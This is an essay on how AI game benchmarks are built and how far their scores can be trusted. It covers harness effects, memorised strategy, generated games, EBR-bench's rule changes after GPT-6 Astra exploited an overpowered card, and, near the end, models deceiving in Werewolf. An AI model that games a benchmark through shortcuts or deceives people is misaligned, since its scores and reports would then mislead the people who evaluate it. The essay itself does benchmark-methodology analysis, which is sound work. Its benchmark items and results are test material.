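Astra may work better in OpenAI's Codex than Opus 5.5 does in Anthropic's Claude Code. But Astra could also have gained more from the higher reasoning effort, or made better use of the hour it had to split between thinking and practice. The gap could also be due to chance, since each version used five new runs per model, and in October the best and worst runs were nine points apart for Astra and eight for Opus 5.5. Testing both models in the September harness at the highest effort, against the October opponents,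 would show how much of the gap depends on the makers' own harnesses.

In October, the models that played more practice games against the seven strongest programs usually scored higher. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 although it practised almost entirely against weaker programs. The differences in practice may reflect the models' judgement, but the working instructions that a coding agent's maker builds into it could also influence how a model spends its hour.

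In September the benchmark's ranking closely matched the one from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but in October it no longer did. McPheeters suggests that developers may be tuning their models for the best-known benchmarks. The new harnesses, the higher effort and the different list of models could also explain the change.

### One harness for all, or each model with its own

The case for a common harness is that when every model has the same tools and information, a better harness can't explain why one of them won. *CodeClash* gives models a bare terminal for this reason, and followers of the Claude runs valued a harness that gave little help for the same reason. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon?* warns that with too much scaffolding, a benchmark hardly tests the models at all.

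A common harness can still favour some models over others. If a lab has trained its model to work with the lab's own tools, testing it without them may hide abilities that users would see every day. Running each model in its maker's harness avoids this and gives a better idea of what the whole product can do. It is also the more cautious choice when testing whether a system could do something dangerous, because an attacker wouldn't limit the model to a neutral set of tools. But a win may then reflect better software around the model.

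The disagreement would matter less if a harness added the same amount to every score. For models $A$ and $B$ and harnesses $h_1$ and $h_2$, the change in the gap between the models is

$$\big[S(A,h_2)-S(A,h_1)\big]-\big[S(B,h_2)-S(B,h_1)\big]$$

where $S$ is the score. If this is zero, either harness gives the same gap. In Candy Crush, o3 gained 541 points from the harness and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 239. Gemini's lead of 71 points became a deficit of 231, a change of 302. Those 302 points belong to neither the model nor the harness alone, so a score can't generally be divided into a share for each.

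Some benchmarks therefore report both kinds of result. *BALROG* accepts new models, which it tests with a simple standard prompt, and new methods of prompting existing models. Hu et al. publish one ranking without the harness and another with it. *GameReplica* (2026), in which agents try to rebuild web games that they can only observe from the outside, compares different models in one harness and then one model in different harnesses. A common harness is a sensible starting point for deciding which model is better, with at least one other harness to check that the order holds. The maker's own harness is more relevant to claims about what people can do with a model today, but the result then has to name the software version as well as the model. McPheeters lists the versions for this benchmark, including Claude Code 2.1.296 and Codex 0.162.1, because an update to either could change a model's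 score even if the model stayed the same.

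## Memorised games, new games and generated games

Even in a fixed harness, a model may win because its training data included the game. Three kinds of earlier exposure matter. In chess, the training data may have contained the exact position along with the best move. It may not have contained the position but have included hundreds of chess books, from which the model learned general principles such as putting rooks on open files. Or the model may have learned habits that help in almost any contest, such as checking the opponent's best reply before committing to a move.

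A model can use exact recall or published strategy in place of reasoning, so both count as contamination in a test of strategic reasoning. Such a test is meant to measure general strategic knowledge, even if the model got it from reading, as people get much of theirs.

Whether prior knowledge of a game is a problem also depends on the claim the score is used to support. Knowing chess openings doesn't undermine the claim that a model plays chess well, because every strong human player has studied them, but it weakens a chess rating as evidence that the model can plan.

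### Ways to detect memorisation

The most direct way to check whether a model may have memorised a game is to search its training data. Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026), in *Cards Against Contamination*, searched C4, a large public collection of web text, and found Zork and other text adventures that researchers use as tests. Such a search shows that a model trained on the collection could have learned the text, but not that it did. It also requires access to the training data, which the leading labs don't publish.

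Researchers can check for memorisation without the training data by comparing a model's output with known text, as Hu et al. did with the Ace Attorney transcripts. A long word-for-word match is strong evidence that the model was trained on the text, but finding no match proves little, because a model can follow a strategy guide without quoting it. The method is also nearly useless for single moves, since a player who works out the best move will often choose the same one the guide recommends.

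Another approach is to change the game. The variant Chess960 shuffles the pieces on each player's back row, which makes memorised openings useless but leaves most other chess strategy intact. Changing how a piece moves would make some of that strategy wrong too. If a model plays equally well after the change, it wasn't relying on whatever the change removed. If it plays worse, it may have been relying on memory, or the new version may be harder. To tell these explanations apart, the test needs a control, such as a search program that uses no memorised strategy.

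### Familiar and randomised chess positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared models on 1,500 positions, 500 of each of these types:

- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- For near-familiar positions, a program started from the normal setup and played ten random legal moves for each side. The researchers discarded any position that was in the database. The rest were new, but many pieces still stood on natural squares.
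- For randomised positions, a program scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board. Most of these positions would never come up in a real game.

Each model received the position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation and named one move. Stockfish then estimated how many centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) the move lost, capped at 1,000. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000.

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. With little or no reasoning, the models did about as badly on randomised positions as a player choosing legal moves at random. Reasoning helped, but each reasoning token brought a smaller relative gain in unfamiliar positions. All the models named illegal moves far more often in these positions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers tested in March 2026 at their lowest reasoning settings, showed the same decline.

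Pleiss and colleagues define the gap between new and familiar positions as a ratio:

$$R=\frac{\text{average loss on new positions}}{\text{average loss on familiar positions}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a model plays familiar and new positions equally well. But comparing models by this ratio can be misleading. A model that loses 10 centipawns on familiar positions and 100 on new ones has a ratio of 10. Another that loses 200 and 400 has a ratio of only 2, although it plays worse on both.

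Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. The result shows that the models didn't apply the rules reliably, but unfamiliarity may not be the only reason. Game Arena's move list helps models that misread the position code, but the randomised positions come without one. Scattering the pieces also probably means that the player whose turn it is starts in check much more often than in an opening, and a player in check has few legal moves.

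The penalty for illegal moves also makes the comparison with random play harsher on the models. If a model names an illegal move in 30% of positions, those moves alone add 300 centipawns to its average loss, while the random player never makes an illegal move. A model could therefore score no better than random even if its legal moves were much better. People rely on familiar patterns too, and without a human baseline the study can't show whether the models' play got worse more sharply than a club player's would.

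These models are now well behind the frontier, and newer ones are much better at some kinds of unfamiliar game. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, frontier models scored below 1% on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set in the standard harness in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9% for the same model. But ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can discover rules, while the chess experiment tests whether it can apply rules it already knows, so Astra might still make mistakes on randomised boards.

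### A card game with hidden cards

Benchmark designers can avoid published strategy by choosing an obscure game, as Epoch AI did with Earthborne Rangers, or by inventing one. Alrashed and colleagues invented a trading card game in the style of Magic: The Gathering for their benchmark, TCG-Bench. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. On each turn, a player draws a card, plays one and attacks. Champions stay on the table and attack repeatedly, Spells work once, and Tricks have an effect, such as blocking a direct attack, when a condition is met. A game lasts about 12 turns, with three or four legal moves on each.

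The rules and the game software are public, but the 30 cards in the official test are private. A model gets descriptions of the cards when it plays and has to work out how they combine. If the cards leak, the researchers can replace them without changing the rest of the game.

The opponent's strength is adjustable. Before each move, the opponent simulates $k$ games for every legal option, with both sides playing at random from then on, and chooses the option with the best average result:

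$$\text{score}(m)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{outcome}(s_i)$$

Here $m$ is the move and $s_i$ is one of the simulated games. With one simulation per move, the opponent is little better than a guesser. With 1,000, its estimates are much more reliable. The researchers tested 17 models, generally over 600 games per level:

| Simulations per move | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
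| Mean win rate of the models | 35.8% | 24.3% | 13.1% | 10.7% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

Not every model played at every level, so these averages don't all cover the same models. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini, so we can't infer from the low scores how current models would do. The benchmark has less room to measure stronger models than the table suggests, because extra simulations only help the opponent find the best move against random play, which can be a poor move against a good player.

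Alrashed and colleagues conclude that the models played worse than a random player. This is puzzling, because the harness substituted a random legal move whenever it couldn't parse a reply. With a more lenient parser that recognised more replies, the largest Qwen model's win rate against the two-simulation opponent rose from about 20% to 33%, which suggests that the model's own moves were better than the random ones they replaced.

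The researchers also deliberately contaminated SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, by training it on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples. Its win rate against the five-simulation opponent rose from 16% to 30%. This shows that a modest amount of game-specific training can nearly double a score, even when it doesn't include the exact test games. But some of the gain may have come from learning the reply format, since fewer unreadable replies would mean fewer random moves. Training another copy on 2,000 examples of a different game in the same format would have tested this.

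Keeping the cards private has limits too, because testing a model through its maker's online service sends the card descriptions to that company. The researchers could replace leaked cards, but the new set might be harder or easier. The largest Qwen model won about 19% of its games against the two-simulation opponent on the public set and 33% on the private set. After replacing the cards, the researchers would have to retest older models before comparing them with new ones.

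### Games written by a model

Designing new games takes time, so some researchers have used a language model to do it. For gg-bench, described in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 two-player games and the code to run them, at a cost of $1,162. They used programs to remove games that crashed, ran too long or needed too much computing, then trained opponents for the remaining games by having them play against themselves.

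Verma and colleagues also wanted every opponent to be beatable. They saved four versions of each opponent during training and played six matches between every pair. If no version won more than 80% of its matches against another, they dropped the game. Otherwise they used the losing version from the most lopsided pair as the test opponent. Only 126 games passed all the filters.

Each language model played 30 games of every kind, with the rules and a list of valid moves in the prompt. The models without special training in reasoning won between 7.4% and 9.5% of their games. From lowest to highest, they were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won 31.1%, 32.5% and 36.3%. These are historical scores, but the gap is large enough that reasoning clearly helped. o1 wrote the games, which may have given it an advantage, but its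 lead over DeepSeek-R1 was well within the error bars.

The filters don't guarantee a good game, and a game of pure chance could easily get through. Four versions of an opponent make six pairs, and a pair passes the 80% test if one version wins five of six matches against the other. If all four versions were equally good and no match were drawn, at least one pair would pass by luck about 77% of the time. Most of the 126 games clearly involve some skill, though, because otherwise GPT-4o would have won about half of them.

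Verma and colleagues checked for faulty code by playing ten of the games, and found that all ten followed their written rules. With a sample that small, as many as a quarter of the games could still be faulty. Games that were easy to program were also more likely to pass the filters. Number games rose from 20% of the original set to 37% of the final one, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%.

A generated game can also be an old game under a new name. The gg-bench game Isolation is equivalent to Dawson's chess, which mathematicians have long studied. Players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13 and can't claim a square next to one already taken. The last player to move wins. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring every move, so a model that moves first and knows this common trick needs no other strategy.

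Verma and colleagues compared the games' code and found much less similarity than in known cases of plagiarism, but different code can implement the same game. When they had GPT-4o write the games instead, only ten of 1,000 passed the filters, and eight of those were close to tic-tac-toe. They expect stronger models to write harder and more varied games. A narrower generator, such as the one for betting games in *GENSTRAT*, produces less variety but allows more control over what the test contains.

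Verma and colleagues published all 126 games, so later models may have trained on them. Anyone can generate a new set, but a change in scores could then come from the games as well as the models. The same is true of new cards in TCG-Bench.

### Slay the Spire and its sequel

Testing models on a famous game and its sequel is another way to look for memorised strategy. In Slay the Spire, the player builds a deck of cards while fighting monsters, and players have had nearly a decade to write about it. The sequel came out in March 2026 with a mixture of old and new characters, cards and enemies. SpireClimb, the Epoch AI benchmark that Chen describes, tests models on both games, which they must play by reading the screen and clicking on it, as a human would.

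Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these win rates:

| | Original, easiest setting | Original, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | not given | 85% | 95% |

GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than Astra at the original's hardest setting, winning 20%, while the other models won almost none of their runs.

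Astra did better on the sequel than on the original, but the sequel's hardest setting is also easier. By rough estimates, top players' odds of winning are about 3.4 times higher in the sequel. Astra's are 2.6 times higher, which would mean that it gained slightly less than people did. But Astra's win rate also rose from 20% to 37% of the human rate. Because the human estimates are so rough, neither comparison shows that Astra does worse on the sequel once difficulty is taken into account. Mantell and Stewart conclude only that the top models' scores on the original didn't come solely from prior knowledge, which seems fair.

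A model's training cut-off is the date after which its lab stopped adding new text to its main training data. If the cut-off falls before a game's release, the model can't have learned strategy guides to that game from this data, although it may know a great deal about the game's predecessor. Astra came out in September 2026, six months after the sequel, so Astra's release date doesn't rule out training on guides to the new game. A public database cited in *AgenticSTS* (2026) already listed 576 of the sequel's cards, 293 relics and 115 monsters by May.

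Models in SpireClimb also had access to the game's wiki when playing the sequel, as Chen and Xie (2026) note in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*. A training cut-off does not limit what a model can read during the test. The sequel runs therefore measure how well models play a recent game with reference material available, which is a useful skill, but they do not test play without published knowledge.

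Other results for the sequel were much worse. Chen and Xie had Astra play 11 games at the hardest setting through a text interface, and it won none. It also lost all eight games in a setting similar to Epoch's. If its true chance of winning were 35%, it would lose 11 in a row less than 1% of the time and eight in a row about 3% of the time. The choice of character may explain part of the difference. All eight games used a character called the Defect, and characters vary a lot in strength. Chen and Xie's own game-playing program won 15.6% of its games with the best character and 1.6% with the worst. Epoch's published data don't link to logs of individual runs, so outsiders can't check those runs.

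Comparing old and new characters within the sequel avoids the difference in difficulty between the two games. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes an informal attempt at this during the month the game was released. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February, so its training could not have included guides to the finished game. Opus and Sonnet 4.6 played four games between them as the Necrobinder, a new character, and never beat the first major boss. As the Ironclad, a character from the original, Opus got well into the second of the game's three acts, where a new boss started a countdown. Opus died after it ended its turn to find out what happened at zero, although it had cards that would have delayed the countdown.

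Prior knowledge also hurt the models' play. They kept refusing new cards to keep the deck small, which can be a good strategy late in a game but is disastrous at the start, when the deck is weak. Knowing published strategy can therefore lower a model's score on a new game as well as raise it.

The Necrobinder is harder to play than the Ironclad, so memorised strategy may not be the only reason for the difference between Claude's results with the two characters. Chen and Xie's program learned only by playing, so strategy guides can't have helped it. At the easiest setting, it won 89.8% of its games as the Ironclad and 72.7% as the Necrobinder. Claude has played too few games to separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. If a few hundred games with each character showed a much wider gap for Claude than for the program, the likely reason would be that Claude relies on writing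 about the original game.

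## Does a high score show the intended skill?

Using an obscure game keeps a model from relying on published strategy, but the model can still find shortcuts in the game itself. It can also score badly for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. Both problems appeared in EBR-bench, Epoch AI's benchmark on the board game Earthborne Rangers, within three months of its launch. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* documents how the test and its results changed.

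### How EBR-bench works

Epoch tests whether models learn from practice by having each one repeatedly play the first five in-game days of a campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours. Those days contain 21 objectives. They are a mix of missions, rewards and notable events, and the model has to discover what they are.

A standard run now consists of ten playthroughs. The first eight are for learning, and the score is the better of the last two. The model is told this at the start, so it can experiment in the first eight, which don't count toward the score. It has a short version of the rules, a map and a tool for looking up cards, and it can open the full rulebook, but it gets no strategy advice.

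Ten playthroughs produce far more text than a model can work with at once, so the harness condenses the history into a summary whenever it reaches a set length. This step, called compaction, happens several times in each playthrough. Specific details survive reliably only if the model writes them in its notes. To improve, a model has to work out what went wrong, write down something useful, and act on it many hours of play later.

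### No improvement in July

For the July 2026 launch, Epoch AI had models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play 10 or 30 times and averaged their scores over the last fifth of the playthroughs. The scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player reached.

A flat score doesn't reveal what the models failed to learn, so Epoch also examined how they played. The main tactical problem was fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so a careless player has less time to complete objectives. Epoch's figures fit a simple formula, which assumes a deck of 24 cards and one card drawn per round:

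$$\text{rounds per day}\approx\frac{24}{1+\text{fatigue per round}}$$

An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and plays 15 rounds a day. Random play takes 3.5 and gets about 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which gave them 7.7 rounds. Their fatigue per round was about halfway between expert and random play, but their number of rounds was much closer to random play.

Fatigue is useful evidence because a model that was learning the tactics should have reduced it, even if its score hadn't risen yet. But it has to be read alongside the record of play. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fatigue fell sharply in playthroughs 21 to 24 of its long run, but only because the model was ending each one as fast as possible to reach the part that counted.

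The models also tried few strategies. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Decks fall into 32 broad types, which combine four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles. Each model used a single type in at least half of its learning playthroughs, and some never used another. Newer models didn't try more decks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 each tried four to five times as many as Opus 4.8. Settling on one deck can be sensible after comparing several, and a model with 24 practice playthroughs had plenty of time to do that.

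In another test, Epoch gave the models all the advice one experienced player could think of. The models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggests that poor notes weren't the whole problem. A later guide with specific step-by-step instructions helped more, so some of the shortfall was due to the first guide.

Epoch concluded that AI systems remain "fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the kinds of material and tasks they trained on. The evidence for this was weaker than the evidence that these models hadn't learned this game. Most models had only one to three runs, and Epoch acknowledged that a better setup might bring out more ability, although its informal trials with code execution, Claude Code and Codex had made no significant difference.

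### Was the setup hiding an ability to learn?

Epoch hired Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, to review the first version at the end of July. The auditors called it "extremely well constructed" as a game benchmark but were less sure about it as a test of learning. They thought it "may measure continual learning", but that the setup failed to bring out abilities the models had.

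The auditors found that models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. They recommended making models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before a compaction, and timing compactions to fall between stages of the game. Epoch AI declined because it thinks a model should be able to keep good notes and cope with compaction. That is reasonable for measuring how a model performs with little help. But it also means a flat score can't show that the model would fail to learn with better support, and Epoch accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can do.

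The auditors also wanted every model to use the same compaction method. Epoch found this compelling but kept each provider's own method, since people using the models for long tasks would probably have it too. The auditors recommended allowing many more playthroughs as well. Epoch tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them because they cost much more and made little difference.

To separate the effect of memory, the auditors proposed runs without notes or compaction. Epoch considered this impractical and compared long runs with short ones instead:

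$$\text{learning score}=\overline{B}_{10}-\overline{B}_{2}$$

$\overline{B}_{10}$ is the average, over several runs, of the better score from the last two of ten playthroughs. $\overline{B}_{2}$ is the average better score when the model gets only two playthroughs and is told that both count. Comparing these averages is fairer than tracking scores across a single run, because a model may score badly in early playthroughs while it experiments. Both averages use the better of two scores, so this selection doesn't favor either one.

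At the time of the audit, the learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. The new comparison therefore supported Epoch's original finding for the models of the time, in this setup. Practice can lower a score if the model writes misleading notes or loses track of the game after repeated compactions.

Memory settings also mattered a great deal. In August, Epoch ran five models with compaction at 250,000 tokens and again with compaction at about 90% of each model's context window. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 3.4, 4.3 and 0.4 points. Changing this one setting moved the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 by about 25 points, or more than five objectives.

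Less memory might help because some models make better use of a short summary than of a long, cluttered history. Epoch had raised the limit for every model in late July, hoping for better results, but for four of these five the old limit was at least as good.

| Version | Date (2026) | Score for each run | Compaction limit | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 1 | Average of the last 20% of playthroughs | 250,000 tokens | 1–3 |
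| 2 | July 27 | Better of the last two playthroughs | About 90% of the model's maximum | At least 10 |
| 3 | August 11 | Better of the last two playthroughs | Both limits, keeping the better result | At least 10 |
| 4 | September 22 | Better of the last two playthroughs, with one card banned | 250,000 tokens, or 90% of the maximum for Fable models | 5 |

Taking the better of two playthroughs raises scores without any change in skill. If a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two objectives, the better of two playthroughs will average about 1.1 objectives more than a single one. Keeping the better of two memory settings raises scores further. Epoch warns that version 1 scores aren't comparable with later ones, but some remain on the leaderboard, where they are the ones without error bars.

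### The human baseline

The first human comparison relied on one experienced player's memory of a near-perfect game. Between July 15 and August 15, 2026, Epoch ran a study with 15 people whose experience of the game varied widely. It recruited them through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. Two dropped out early, and Epoch excluded them from the results.

The participants played through a text interface built on the same game engine the models used, with colours and boxes added to make it easier to use. They had the same information and the same ten playthroughs as the models, but could finish early by declaring in advance that their next two playthroughs would count. Epoch strongly discouraged them from looking for help online. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for a score of at least 10 objectives, which it labelled "better than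 AI", and a 50% bonus for at least 15, which it labelled "expert performance". The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

This is an unusually careful baseline for such a long game, but thirteen acquaintances of a benchmark team don't represent people in general. If the two who left were struggling, excluding them also raised the average. The baseline is more useful for showing that people can master the game in the time allowed than for placing a model precisely within the human range.

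Epoch couldn't measure human learning with the formula it used for models, because a person can be a beginner only once. Instead, it subtracted the better of each person's first two scores from the better of their final two. People knew that their early playthroughs didn't count, so they might have held back at first and then appeared to learn more than they did. Epoch reviewed the records and found no one treating those playthroughs as disposable.

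### The card that beat the game

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the summary of an October update on Epoch AI's profile page for Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's developers. The card let Astra avoid much of the fatigue management and route planning that the game normally requires. Earlier models had played the same card without working out what it could do.

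Epoch AI banned the card, which no longer appears in the game or in any of the reference material that models can read. Epoch said it wanted to measure a model's broader ability to learn, not whether the model could find "one weird trick".

There is a good case against the ban. Astra broke no rules and was following its instructions to get the highest score it could. Looking for the strongest legal cards is a normal part of any deck-building game, and the best human participant used the same card. Seeing the potential in a card that other players had overlooked is also an achievement. Most employers would call it learning on the job if an employee noticed something everyone else had missed and used it to do the work in half the time.

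The case for the ban depends on what Epoch wanted to infer from the score. Managing fatigue, planning routes and improving a deck over ten playthroughs requires learning many connected things, but a player who finds the card may need only one of them, so a perfect score no longer shows that the player has learned the rest. A perfect score also leaves no room to measure further improvement. If a later model's training data included one sentence about the card, that sentence could help it more than a whole strategy guide, and the model would then score well without learning anything from practice.

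How Astra found the trick matters even if the benchmark is meant only to measure learning. If Astra spotted the card's potential by reading the card list before its first game, its score reflects good analysis. If it noticed after several playthroughs that days with the card went better, its score reflects the learning Epoch set out to detect. Comparing ten-playthrough and two-playthrough runs, with the card allowed in both, would help distinguish these explanations.

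On balance, banning the card seems right for a test of learning across the whole game, as long as the unrestricted results remain available. Those results better show how well a model can do at Earthborne Rangers. Epoch plans to run new models both with and without the card, but only the results without it go on the leaderboard. It will publish notable results from runs with the card in separate articles.

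### Changing the rules after seeing the results

If a benchmark's designers respond to surprising scores by banning whatever strategy the best model found, but never loosen the rules when models do badly, they can keep scores low indefinitely. EBR-bench doesn't show that pattern so far, since the scoring changes over the summer mostly raised scores. But each change was another choice that Epoch made after seeing results.

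Epoch announced and explained the ban. It also tested several leading models other than Astra with and without the card, and found no significant change in their scores. It replaced the published scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 with results under the new rule. Older models keep their original scores, which is probably harmless if none of them could exploit the card.

The human baseline is a bigger problem. Epoch collected it before the ban, and the best participant used the card, so the top human score on the chart comes from an easier game than the one models now play. A model that scores below 21 today hasn't necessarily done worse than that person would under the same rules. Asking a few participants to play again without the card would give a fairer comparison, although they now have far more practice than a new model gets.

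Designers can also decide in advance what would count as bypassing the intended skill. For EBR-bench, a natural warning sign would be a high score from a player who manages fatigue badly or hardly needs to manage it. Someone can then read the record of that run and decide whether the strategy is a clever use of the game or a way around it. This would still require judgement, but the decision would depend less on which model had just done well.

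Astra's result also shows why a benchmark needs checking more than once. The card was already there in July, when the auditors found no particular flaws in the tasks, but only a stronger player exposed the problem. A test that separates weak models well may stop measuring the intended skill just as models become good enough for the results to be interesting.

### Later models that learned from practice

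By October, the benchmark was in its fourth version. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other leading models completed between two and three more. Five objectives is nearly a quarter of the total, so the July finding no longer describes the best models.

The smaller gains are less certain because version 4 has only five runs per model. If the standard deviation between runs is two objectives, the margin of error for the difference between two five-run averages is nearly three objectives. A gain of five would be well outside that margin, but a gain of two could be chance.

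Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, the newest result, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The article is undated but probably only a few days old, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the series it belongs to, had entries up to December 3, 2026 and did not list it.

Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives is hard to reconcile with calling these models the first. However, the October figure came from a single setting, which may have differed from the standard test, and it may not have held up elsewhere. The comparison with people also needs care, because Epoch measured human learning differently and the participants could still use the card that was later banned. Some of their improvement may have come from discovering that card, which models in the standard test can no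 longer do.

Epoch AI attributes the progress partly to better notes. In July it had wondered whether models would learn to write and use good notes at the same time, or would first get better at following notes supplied by others. Improvement in the learning score requires both skills, so the score alone can't be used to tell which of these happened. Giving one model's notes to another would help separate the two skills. If a model that writes poor notes improves sharply with a strong model's notes, its own notes were limiting its score.

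Adding helper agents might also improve the results without making the main model better at learning. Epoch added a version in which a lead agent can direct up to four others, each playing its own game, because models kept returning to the same strategies. Four agents may well try more decks than one, but some of that variety would come from the harness, so Epoch keeps the single-agent version for its leaderboard.

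### Chess puzzles with one right answer

Chess Puzzles, Epoch's other game benchmark of this kind, avoids many of these difficulties by measuring much less. The model has to name the best move in each of 100 positions. Only one move counts in each, so the model can't score points by finding an unexpected route to victory.

A program produces the positions by playing games. The first six moves on each side are random, which makes memorised openings less useful. Stockfish then plays on at a randomly chosen strength. Once the game is over, Stockfish at full strength looks for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed. The program discards positions where that move captures an undefended piece or uses a less valuable piece to take a more valuable one. Epoch added this filter before testing any model, because a model could solve many of those positions by capturing whatever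 piece was available. About five simulated games yield one puzzle, so replacing the whole set would take around 500 games.

Epoch AI also gave 20 randomly chosen puzzles to each of five people, who worked alone without an engine:

| Player | Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| C | 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
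| D | 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 (online) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

Player D's score covers only 19 puzzles, because Epoch accidentally showed that player the engine's solution to one. The players' results give some idea of the puzzles' difficulty, but they don't establish that the puzzles measure chess strength. Player B matched someone rated 365 points higher and did much better than Player C. With only 20 puzzles, a score of 75% has a 95% interval from about 53% to 89%, so such reversals are unsurprising. Models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on this sample than on the full set, so a fair comparison with these players would use the models' results on the sample.

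Generality Labs audited the puzzles in October 2026 and gave them its "Verified" verdict. Most of the problems it found were in the software around the chess. Some Claude models often used up their token budget without submitting an answer, which counted as a wrong move. A language model extracted each answer from the reply and rarely made a mistake. Epoch had also recorded runs with different token budgets and extraction models as a single version.

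Epoch fixed these problems in a second version, released on October 14. A program now compares the submitted move with the answer key. If a reply hits the model's own length limit, the harness prompts it to continue, and if the whole budget runs out, the model has to answer at once with minimal reasoning. Epoch reran every model it could and published the code and a record of changes. Scores were broadly similar, which suggests that the old faults hadn't distorted the overall results much.

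Epoch can't establish which version of Stockfish produced the answer key, so nobody can reproduce the original choice of best moves exactly. Still, anyone can check the answers with a current engine, which is much easier than checking whether a ten-playthrough score reflects learning. But the test doesn't measure whether a model improves with practice or can carry out a plan after the first move.

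### Testing parts of strategy separately

A benchmark can also keep the setting of a large game but break it into smaller tests. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *RTSGAMEBENCH*, do this with Beyond All Reason, a real-time strategy game with larger maps and armies than StarCraft II. Their benchmark includes full matches, from one-on-one duels to free-for-alls, but a loss in a full match could come from a weak economy, poor scouting or bad coordination. They therefore added five mini-games, each at three levels of difficulty:

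- **Resource management:** the model has to meet production and economic targets before time runs out.
- **Spatial and temporal reasoning:** it defends several buildings against attacks from different directions at different times, with a fixed force.
- **Opponent modelling:** it scouts a fortified base and then tries to destroy a key structure inside.
- **Collaboration:** it fights alongside an ally controlled by the game's built-in AI, against two opponents.
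- **Adversarial planning:** it prepares for waves of enemies whose makeup it knows in advance.

The restrictions make each test more specific. In the defence game, for example, the model can't build or produce anything, so it can't make up for poor positioning with a bigger army. The whole map is also visible, so the model can't fail because of poor scouting. In all the mini-games, the action pauses until the model replies, so its speed doesn't matter.

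To check the design, Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how much each mini-game called for each of the five skills. Every game scored highest on the skill it was built around, but also called for others. The researchers therefore describe the mini-games as probes of behaviour under a particular demand and don't claim that they isolate separate abilities. The results suggest that models have different strengths across the five skills. In full games, leading models struggled where people succeeded, especially when they had to work with allies or face several opponents.

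The ratings measure what people think a game requires, which isn't always what a model needs to win. A panel asked about Earthborne Rangers in July would presumably have rated fatigue management as essential, but Astra later found a way to avoid most of it. The collaboration game could have a similar weakness. The winner is the team with the better combined score for damage dealt and forces preserved, so a model that fights well alone might win while ignoring its ally.

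A stronger check would be to remove the need for the intended skill. To test for collaboration, researchers could replace the ally with one that acts at random and adjust the opposition to keep the overall difficulty similar. A model that had been coordinating with its ally should do worse, because it could no longer predict the ally's actions. If a model's score stayed the same, the game probably wasn't testing collaboration in that model, however highly people had rated the game for that skill.

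## Ability or willingness in games of deception, negotiation and escalation

In games that reward lying, a low score has one more possible cause. A model that keeps losing as a werewolf may be bad at bluffing. It may also be able to bluff but hold back because its training discouraged lying. The first model lacks ability and the second lacks willingness, but their win rates can be identical:

$$P(\text{deceives})=P(\text{tries})\times P(\text{succeeds}\mid\text{tries})$$

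Suppose one model tries to deceive at 90% of its opportunities and succeeds in 30% of its attempts, while another tries at 30% and succeeds in 90%. Both fool their opponents at 27% of their opportunities. If a new prompt made both try every time and their success rates stayed the same, the first would rise only to 30% and the second to 90%.

High scores are also hard to interpret. The rules of Werewolf allow lying and all the players expect it, so a model's lies in the game are weak evidence that it would lie to a user. A person who bluffs at poker may likewise be honest about money.

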